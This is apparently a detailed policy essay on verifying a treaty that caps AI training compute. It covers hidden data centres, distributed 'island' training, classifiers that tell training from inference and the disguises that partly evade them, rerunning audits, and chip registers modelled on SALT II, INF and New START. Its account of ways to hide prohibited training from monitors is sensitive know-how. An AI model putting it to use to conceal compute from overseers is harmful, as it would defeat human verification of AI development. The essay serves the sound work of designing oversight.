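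The calculation also assumes a 90-day run, and a cheater need not hurry. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. A site at the edge of detectability could thus do the prohibited run already, with some patience. What limits patience is that a slow run may finish after somebody else has done the same thing with newer methods. Parshall uses a standard formula for the longest run worth starting:

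longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware value + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that alone limits a sensible run to about 200 days. But under a treaty like MIRI's, which would restrict research and chip production, Parshall assumes that efficiency grows by 50% a year, hardware improves by 6% and spending rises by 3%, which raises the limit to about 740 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Restricting research therefore has the side effect of making a small, slow, hidden run more worthwhile.

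Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if parties track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. An early search would take place while the sites that matter were still fairly large. Relying on one search makes the accuracy of the first chip declarations unusually important.

### Acting on an uncertain picture

Poor visibility matters even more to a strategy that relies on attacking what a state can see, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe each other well enough for the scheme to be stable.

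The first difficulty he sees is that the chips, computing power and data centres they would observe may not show how close a rival is to superintelligence, since progress also comes from algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Progress may also come too quickly for an intelligence service to report it in time, and it may happen in many laboratories at once. Finally, the spying itself could provoke a crisis, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

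Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and that their government might then sabotage a harmless project. Arnold also worries that the analysts might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are dangers of racing towards superintelligence in general. Rivals would spy, misread each other and be tempted to strike early whether or not anyone had named the situation. They also think the targets are easier to see than Arnold allows, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They expect the dangerous phase, in which AI systems do AI research on their own, to take months or years to produce superintelligence,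 which would leave time to act. States could begin with their own intelligence gathering and later add verification, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't answer Arnold's main point. The uncertainty matters just as much to a state deciding whether to attack, even if it would have existed anyway. The argument from size is right about today's largest campuses but gets weaker with every gain in efficiency, as the calculation above shows. It also establishes only that the building is visible. In Arnold's example of the cloud service, outsiders can see the building but can't tell what is happening inside it.

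A treaty eases both problems. Arnold's objection to chips and data centres as measures of progress is weaker against a cap on training runs, because a party needs to know only whether a run exceeded the cap, though the cap must remain meaningful. A treaty can also let one side ask for an explanation or an inspection before it responds to a suspected violation. Without such a process, the dispute over the alleged nuclear test of 2020 has not been settled. The on-site inspections that might have settled it are not available, and American officials now cite the alleged test to explain why the United States may resume testing "on an equal basis".

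### Training spread over many small sites

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on developers continuing to gather their chips in one place. Developers do this now because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, which is fastest inside one building. But researchers have developed methods that reduce the need for constant communication, the best known of which is DiLoCo. Each site, or "island", trains its own complete copy of the model for a while on its own share of the data. The islands then combine their changes to the model and continue training from the result. Because they communicate only occasionally, the links between them can be much slower.

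This opened a gap in MIRI's draft treaty, which left groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. The draft banned networking such groups together for a training run, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban would still have to be enforced. Anyone whose small site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger network. A MIRI researcher built a simulator to extend published experiments to untested sizes, and used it to look for a remedy.

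The remedy was to limit memory as well as speed. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would now also have to be registered. Each island must hold the whole model, so the limit restricts how large a model the islands can train. MIRI estimates that it nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

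MIRI then gives several reasons to expect such a scheme to fail. The parties would have located most existing chips at the start, so few would be available. A frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The treaty would reward and protect whistleblowers, and with so many people involved, somebody would probably report the scheme. The United States and China could also demand inspections, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others.

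This is a good argument about very large runs, but MIRI's treaty would also prohibit much smaller ones. The 320 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could be split among 20 sites of 16 chips each, or somewhat more sites to allow for the inefficiency of training across separate locations. A handful of trusted people could look after 20 sites, so detecting such a run would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips went.

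Parshall proposes another way to find small sites, by their electricity use. He estimates that an island of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American households, so it could not plausibly run on a home's supply. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than that on average, but most of them use less power at night, while an island runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load nearly as flat as an island's would be. An island with its own meter would therefore be fairly easy to identify, and inspectors could visit the few innocent buildings that looked similar.

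Utilities have used electricity data to find hidden operations before. Sacramento's municipal utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of an island's load, and passed the lists to the police. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total recorded by customers' meters, and used the gaps to locate the theft. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing about 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%, but a treaty might not survive if up to a fifth of violations went undetected.

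Grid data cannot directly reveal an island that shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall calculates how many sites inspectors would need to visit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one island of a hidden network. In many of his scenarios, the number is comparable to the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that OSHA, the American safety regulator, carries out each year. He leaves aside both sites that generate their own power and the privacy objections to searching customers' records.

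Parshall has in mind private operators hiding from their own government, which can order a utility to hand over its data. A state that was cheating would control the utility, the records and the domestic inspectors. The method is useful to a rival state only if the treaty lets foreign inspectors see the grid data and check some of the meters themselves.

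## Telling training from inference inside a declared data centre

Inspectors who can enter a data centre know where the chips are, but they still have to establish what the chips are doing. A cap on training runs lets people keep using existing models, so each party would declare an inference fleet, meaning the chips that serve finished models. Those chips can also train new models. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy only about 320 chips for 90 days, or 0.3% of the total, and the racks would look the same to a visitor.

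### What the chips do differently

Inference consists only of forward passes, in which a chip uses the model's weights to predict the next token. Training also starts with a forward pass but adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. An optimizer then uses these results, called gradients, to change the weights. Both passes rely on the same kind of multiplication, so a chip needs no special part for training.

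Training and inference differ most visibly in the traffic between chips. A large training run divides its data among many groups of chips, each of which holds a copy of the model. After every step the groups have to combine their gradients, which include one value for every weight. Groups that serve customers can work separately, because each only takes in questions and sends out answers.

Training and inference also use memory differently. During training, chips store gradients and the optimizer's state alongside the weights, which keep changing. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and much of the remaining memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing.

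Training differs from inference in the rhythm of its power use and also in the energy it needs for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator cannot avoid using this extra energy without giving up the training. But an inspector can use the ratio only with a reliable figure for how much text the chips processed, because a power meter does not count tokens.

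### Why reinforcement learning narrows the gap

During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts at a task do not exchange gradients and need only an updated copy of the weights from time to time, so their work looks like ordinary inference from outside.

How much of the work is inference depends on how much of the generated text the developer trains on. Suppose generating a token costs one unit of computation and training on it costs three. Chips also tend to achieve lower utilisation during inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 20% for inference and 40% for training as an example. If f is the share of generated text that the developer trains on, then:

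share of chip time spent on inference = (1 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.2 + 3f ÷ 0.4)

A developer who trains on all the text it generates spends 40% of chip time on inference, rising to 73% if it keeps only the best quarter. Scher and Thiergart warn that the computing used for training could shift much further towards generating data, leaving changes to the weights as a small part of the total.

An inspector therefore needs to know where the generated text goes, as well as whether the chips are doing inference. Answers for customers leave the building, whereas attempts in reinforcement learning go to a program that scores them and then to the chips that train the model. Text that stays inside is weak evidence of a violation, though, because AI companies also use their own models to write code. If a treaty counts the inference behind a training run towards the cap, somebody has to record what each job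 was for.

### The SALT II rule for bombers and tankers

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with aircraft. The 1979 SALT II treaty limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 31 refuelling tankers of the same Myasishchev type as one of its heavy bombers.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give its tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Each side had to be able to verify the differences by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, though the parties could take cooperative measures to make this easier.

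The link to function mattered because a coat of paint would not have shown that a tanker was unable to drop bombs. The treaty accepted less for some aircraft. Existing bombers without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that carried them, and paint might have satisfied that rule. The treaty also put the burden on the owner, since an aircraft without the required difference counted as a bomber.

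The precedent is more useful for its wording than as evidence that the approach worked. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, neither side ratified SALT II, although both honoured it until 1986. The six-month deadline for the tankers therefore never took legal effect.

### Putting the difference in the chips or the cables

The direct equivalent for AI would be a chip that runs models well but trains them badly. Several companies, including Groq and Amazon, already sell chips designed for inference. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could easily adapt some of these for training, while others may be too inflexible. They estimate that chips suitable for a treaty would take 1 to 4 years to develop. Blocking the backward pass on general-purpose chips would be harder, because the mathematics is so similar to that of permitted work. They estimate that this would take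 2 to 15 years and say it may be impossible.

Even a successful design would not affect the millions of chips already in use. An inspector also could not confirm the difference by looking at a chip, as a satellite analyst could with an aircraft, so the inspector would have to trust the design and the factory.

Scher and Thiergart's more promising idea is to restrict the network connections between chips. Operators would arrange chips in "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Each pod could still run inference, but pods could not exchange gradients quickly enough for a large training run. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the network equipment, without anyone needing to see the operator's code or weights.

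To set the speed, they work through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Each pod of 128 H100s had to send its gradients about every 6.2 seconds during training. For inference, they estimate that a pod could read about 40,000 tokens a second, at no more than 17 bits each:

training: 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

inference: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

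Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much capacity. To allow for newer training methods that communicate less, Scher and Thiergart assume a 10,000-fold reduction in this requirement, to about 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second would still slow such a run about a hundredfold while leaving enough capacity for text.

That limit would inconvenience honest operators. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allowed fast transfers at agreed times, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might need more capacity than the limit allows. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the equipment would take one to two years to develop, and they expect the limit to need revision as training methods change. If generating data came to account for most of the computation in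 training, slow links would not affect most of the work.

The method also suits high compute thresholds better than low ones. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days without using another pod. This is far below a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but four times the 10²³ that Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training. A treaty with such a low cap would need either a second method of checking or much smaller pods, which would make serving large models less efficient.

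Slow cables are still the closest counterpart to the SALT II rule, because the visible difference restricts what the equipment can do. But they would give a rival less warning, because engineers can replace network equipment quickly, while turning a tanker back into a bomber takes factory work.

### Recognising training from physical readings

An inspector could also leave the equipment alone and try to recognise training from its effects. Researchers published three experiments on this in 2026, and all three included attempts to mislead the monitor.

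Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise training. Over five rounds, they designed new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on them. It always detected disguises included in its training data, so its performance on unfamiliar ones is the more useful measure.

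Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second, in five-second recordings, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The most recognisable part of training was the optimizer update, during which power use briefly dips because the chip's memory speed limits that step.

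Kimpson and colleagues measured furthest from the chip, using a simulated meter for a whole facility. They tracked the rhythm of training with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. The method needs only two readings a second, so the technical requirements for the meter are fairly modest.

| Experiment | Equipment | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine Nvidia chip models, with up to eight chips working together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected when the classifier had not seen the disguise |
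| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute periods missed, but 87% of runs caught within a day |

The results are encouraging, especially because disguising training made it much less efficient. In the H200 experiment, disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' study, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model. These losses of efficiency might well deter a company, but a government that badly wanted the result might accept them, and nobody has yet shown that current detection methods would work against such a government.

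Each experiment also leaves out something a treaty would need. The built-in sensors are cheap, but the operator's software reports the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari have to assume secure hardware that prevents tampering. External probes avoid that problem, but inspectors would have to install and guard a great many. A facility meter is much simpler, but Kimpson and colleagues tested it on training runs that made up 20% to 90% of the AI load. The 320 chips in this section's opening example are about 0.3% of the fleet. To look for a run that small, inspectors would presumably need meters on individual racks or rows.

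False alarms would also be a problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, about 3,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 doing only inference would appear to be training at any moment. Inspectors could ignore brief, scattered alarms and look for many chips triggering them together, but they would need to test that rule on a real fleet. Kimpson and colleagues note that some permitted work, such as running a model through a long batch of test questions, can also have a regular rhythm.

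Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing each data centre with its own past behaviour. Inspectors would briefly see the code while the centre ran its usual permitted work, and record the power use and network traffic. Later they would need only the readings, and could ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. In 1988 the superpowers took measurements at each other's nuclear test sites for a similar purpose. But the rock at a test site stays much the same for decades, while AI companies change their models and software all the time. Inspectors would need to see the code again after each major change, which would risk exposing secrets.

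### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

Physical readings may show that chips are training without showing which model, or whether the run is permitted. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check in 2023, building on earlier work by Jia and colleagues. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the check works as follows:

1. The operator keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
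2. The chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights in their memory, which ties the record to what they actually held.
3. Inspectors choose segments of the record at random. A data centre that both sides trust starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the segment, and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. Inspectors add up the chip time that the confirmed work required and compare it with all the time the chips had available.

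Shavit's proposal also requires each new run to start from weights that inspectors can confirm are random, to show that the run does not continue an earlier one. Choi and colleagues added tests in 2023 to detect false records. One test checks whether a partly trained model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently.

A small sample can be enough. If a fraction f of the declared segments is false, and rerunning always exposes a false one, then the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is:

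chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, inspectors need to check 59 segments if 5% are false, and about 935 if 0.32% are false, the share of the fleet that the 10²⁴ run would occupy. For a given share of false segments, this number does not depend on the size of the fleet, so the trusted data centre can be much smaller than the one it checks.

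Two runs of the same program on AI chips can differ slightly, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to accept these small differences without accepting false results. Total chip time is also uncertain. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An honest operator could therefore have a gap in its accounts five times the size of a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

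The IAEA's accounting for uranium also has gaps of this kind, but inspectors can return and weigh the material again. Once an operator has used an hour of chip time, only the records of it remain, so it is important to have monitoring equipment in place from the first day of an agreement.

The other difficulty is that rerunning requires the operator to give the code, data and weights to a trusted data centre. With these, the data centre can confirm almost anything about a run, but ideally it would report only whether the record was correct. Scher and Thiergart think building a data centre that both governments trusted would take one to six years, and they suggest that staff who live on site and have little outside contact could substitute for some of the missing technology.

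### Combining methods and building what is missing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. The layers are meant for rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They treat recognising training from physical readings as a supplement, because it cannot distinguish a permitted run from a prohibited one. They also propose a more detailed use of sensors, which compares the readings with what the declared work should have produced.

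The table lists the main things Baker and colleagues think each layer requires. Most time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024). The estimate for features inside chips is one that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites for devices that count a chip's operations.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | What must exist first | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
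| Security features inside chips | Which code and data each chip used, from records the chip signs | Secure designs that chip makers adopt and both sides can examine | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to deploy widely |
| Taps on the network | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Taps that both sides trust, and a way to interpret the traffic | Under 2 years for a first version, 2–5 for more general devices |
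| External sensors, with rerunning | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' time | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a trusted data centre | 1–2 years for sensors, 1–6 for the data centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Protection for staff and regular contact with inspectors | Little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Agreed limits on the questions | Little preparation |
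| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Existing agencies | Available now |

Security features inside the chips would give the most exact information, but Baker and colleagues consider them the hardest to trust. The same chip would do the work and report on it, and a rival's companies might have designed and built it. Security researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. If a flaw could not be repaired, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

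Taps and sensors avoid the worst of this because both sides can examine them, and engineers can add at least some versions to existing chips. They are less precise, however, and Baker and colleagues think they would work best where a fairly small share of computing can acceptably go undeclared. At a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP this may be tolerable, since a 90-day violation would need about 320,000 H100s, too many to hide in a fleet of 100,000. At 10²⁴ FLOP it is probably not, because the whole violation could fall within the margin of error. The low thresholds that MIRI prefers on safety grounds are therefore the hardest to verify inside a data centre.

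The six layers are also not fully independent. Both taps and sensors may rely on a trusted data centre to analyse what they collect, so a flaw there could weaken two layers at once. The three layers that rely on people could start soon, and could catch attempts to tamper with the other three. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and many such contributors might notice a prohibited project. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce those numbers, although data centres would still need people to build and maintain them.

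Progress depends partly on money. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The exceptions they mention are $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to chips, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and that developing them may take about as long as a few companies continue to dominate chip production.

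Governments that want an agreement before the tools are ready could borrow another rule from SALT II. Some Soviet silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk held missiles with several warheads, while others that looked much the same held missiles with one. The treaty counted every silo in both areas towards the stricter limit on missiles with several warheads. An AI treaty could likewise count every chip in a fleet as a training chip until its owner showed otherwise. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips, but each party would have to fit the chips that serve its customers under the limit on training chips.

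## Counting chips under a ceiling

Even if a treaty counted every chip as a training chip, inspectors would still need to know how many chips there are. Parties to arsenal treaties solved this problem for missiles by defining the item, declaring what they held, listing each item individually, watching the factories, and agreeing how to destroy the surplus. It helped that missiles were large, few and owned by governments. AI chips are small, numerous and mostly privately owned, though only a few factories can make them.

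### How the INF Treaty and New START counted missiles

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, each side declared how many missiles of each banned type it held and where. Inspectors visited those sites in the summer of 1988 and compared what they found with the declarations. By 1991 they had watched crews destroy 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones, mostly by burning, crushing or blowing them up.

Each side also wanted to know that the other was not building replacements. The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside, so up to 30 American inspectors lived beside it for 13 years. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but Scher and colleagues note that they could not enter the plant.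 Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the American Pershing II. The method suited factories that made a small number of products too big to smuggle out.

New START set a ceiling, which needs more detailed records than a ban. After 1991, any missile of a type banned by the INF Treaty was a violation wherever an inspector saw one. Under New START, an inspector who saw a missile had to know whether it was one of the permitted ones, so the treaty gave every missile and bomber its own number in a shared database. A missile missing from the database would have been evidence of cheating even if the declared total was within the limit. The parties first exchanged this data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force in 2011 and updated it every six months. They also notified each other of changes between updates, including 48 hours' warning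 before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. By the time Russia suspended its participation in 2023, they had exchanged more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections.

A chip register could work the same way. Inspectors could not count millions of chips by hand, but they could pull a few from a rack and look up their serial numbers.

This kind of check works only where inspectors already know to look. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the INF Treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The Soviet Union had left these missiles off its lists, and said that it had transferred them before signing and no longer owned them. A few dozen missiles were missing from the count even though only governments held them, and chips change hands far more often.

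### What is known about where the chips are

Nobody has a register of the world's AI chips. The nearest thing is Epoch AI's ownership count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to estimate how much hardware could be hidden. Epoch AI puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents and assigns 15.7 million to named companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the number of physical chips is different.

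The count runs to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent one-year figure of 2.6. At those rates, the total would now be roughly 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents.

A treaty would also need much more information than which company owns each chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the count describes dividing Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers using analysts' estimates, then adjusting the result against what those companies say they spent. This gives a reasonable estimate of how much Microsoft owns, but it cannot provide the chips' serial numbers or addresses. The figures also leave out chips smuggled into China and manufacturers' unsold stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

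Locations come from a separate Epoch AI database, the source of the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten report. That figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, is out of date. The database then covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate on 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sites. The increase in coverage over about a year is encouraging because one research institute achieved it using mostly public information. Governments could presumably do better, but the remaining sites are smaller and harder to find.

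Koopmanschap and Barten think that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. If a million H100s ran together for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is three times the highest proposed cap and about six times the largest known training run, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Cheating this way is unlikely, because a million H100s would draw about 1.6 gigawatts and would have to sit in very visible buildings or be scattered over many small ones. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that no analyst has looked into, so they are not necessarily hidden.

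Smaller violations are more worrying because they need so few chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 320 H100s for 90 days, or roughly one in 10,000 of the 3.36 million in the "other" group. To rule out such a run, a baseline would have to account for 99.99% of that group, whereas about 90% would be enough for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A low cap on training runs therefore requires a nearly complete inventory of chips.

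The parties would also have to agree whose chips are whose, as with the East German missiles. An American company may own chips in a data centre abroad and rent them to a Chinese customer, which US export controls generally permit, according to Epoch AI. A treaty could count those chips against the owner's country, the country where they are, or the user's country. The choice could change a country's total considerably. Chinese owners held about 5.5% of the world's computing power in the ownership count, while Epoch AI's customs data suggests that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, though part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different periods and use different methods. Counting by location is probably best for a treaty, because an inspector can visit a building but cannot easily tell who is using its chips from another continent. The treaty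 would also need a rule on renting, because otherwise a party that had reached its ceiling could rent chips abroad.

### Watching the factories

The strongest argument for a chip ceiling is that production is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC also dominates the packaging process that joins logic to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think that two or three factories probably make most of the world's AI chips. A secret factory for frontier chips is not a realistic worry at present. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even a future one would be larger and easier to find than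 the hidden data centres it supplied.

Inspectors at a chip factory would have to check far more items than the inspectors at Votkinsk did. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 9,000 a day. Inspectors could not examine each one at the gate, and a person can carry several out in a bag. They also could not easily tell from the outside what a chip does, although Scher and colleagues say that AI chips can be distinguished from the phone chips made in the same factories by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

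Inspectors would have to rely more on accounting records, as the IAEA does with uranium. Chip makers already test and record what they produce, and inspectors could check those records against deliveries from suppliers. For example, an H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. An inspector who knew how many stacks the three memory makers had delivered, and how many chips had left the packaging plant, could see whether the two figures matched. A factory that wanted to hide chips would then need help from its suppliers. Packaging is probably the best stage to focus on, because few plants do it and a chip becomes useful for AI only once it has its memory.

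The location of the chip factories makes an agreement harder. Votkinsk was in the Soviet Union and Magna was in the United States, so each side accepted inspectors in return for sending its own. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which could not join a treaty as an ordinary party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet allows IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. That precedent helps, but China would presumably want its own people to watch the factories that supply its rival. Taiwan would find that much harder to accept than inspectors from an international agency.

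China also has a growing chip industry, which inspectors would need to cover from the start. Chips made before monitoring began would remain outside the factory accounts, though rapid growth would shrink their share of the total. If capacity kept multiplying by 2.6 a year, they would make up under 40% of it after one year and about 15% after two. If a ceiling stopped this growth, the old chips would stay a large share of the stock until they wore out.

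### The regime Scher and colleagues propose

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed plan for counting chips. The plan relies on gathering groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, and the treaty's technical body could order a party to use fewer facilities if there were too many to monitor. The threshold is fairly low, since three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed it. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

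The table compares its main provisions with what the missile treaties did.

| Step | Missile treaties | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Define the item | Named types of missile, launcher and bomber | Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory |
| Declare a baseline | New START: within 45 days | Within 120 days, with location, type, quantity and any serial numbers |
| Keep it current | New START: every six months, with notices in between | Every 90 days, with 14 days' notice and prior approval for each transfer |
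| Watch production | INF: inspectors outside one plant on each side | Tracking from fabrication until installation in a declared facility |
| Destroy the surplus | Burning, crushing or cutting under observation | Supervised destruction with a certificate; broken chips count as working until then |

The baseline would be hard to complete in the time allowed. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's stock of chips would grow by more than a third during the 120 days, whereas the number of American and Russian missiles hardly changed while the first New START database was compiled. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could instead declare sites in stages, beginning with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, though they accept that this would give a cheater more time to hide smaller groups of chips. Parties could also stop deliveries until the register was complete, which would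 be expensive but would give inspectors a fixed number to check.

Since companies own most of the chips, a government would first have to make them report what they hold, then use sales records and interviews with data centre technicians to find any companies that did not. It helps that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For the remainder, the other side would depend largely on how honestly and well the government searched. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could deliberately undermine its own search, and they rely on intelligence services and short-notice inspections to deter this.

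Groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would remain outside the register. The draft forbids splitting larger groups to escape registration and requires parties to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone combines small ones. In theory, a million H100s could legally stay unregistered in 62,500 groups of 16. Scher and colleagues do not expect many unregistered chips, and they chose the trigger partly because individuals rarely own that many. But under a true ceiling, nobody would count unregistered chips towards the limit. A drafter might therefore want to register every new chip at the factory, however few its buyer owns, and use the 16-chip trigger only to decide which sites to monitor.

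Two of the production provisions go further than anything in the missile treaties. Factories that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many chips the world produces each year. Parties could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but the council would have to agree unanimously to any sale of chip-making equipment, which can keep making chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty. Sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused, which would give those countries a reason to join.

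Destroying chips would become routine work. AI chips usually last only a few years, while the United States has kept Minuteman III missiles in service since 1970. A party that held 10 million chips and replaced them every four years would have to retire about 6,800 a day, more than twice as many items as the INF Treaty eliminated in total. Shredding a chip is much easier than burning a rocket motor, but it is harder to prove from a distance. To comply with START, the United States cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them. For chips, somebody has to stand by the shredder to check that the owner has not substituted cheaper ones for those on the certificate. Scher and colleagues would also ban the salvage of parts, whereas the INF Treaty let each side keep the warheads and guidance systems from its missiles.

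Under the draft treaty, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what chips are doing, their owner must switch them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This is a useful fallback because it is much easier to confirm that a building is drawing no power than to work out what its chips are computing. It would also be very expensive, since a million idle H100s would represent about $31 billion of hardware at the price Scher and colleagues give. A party that left the treaty could also turn its chips back on.

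### Chips, speed or memory

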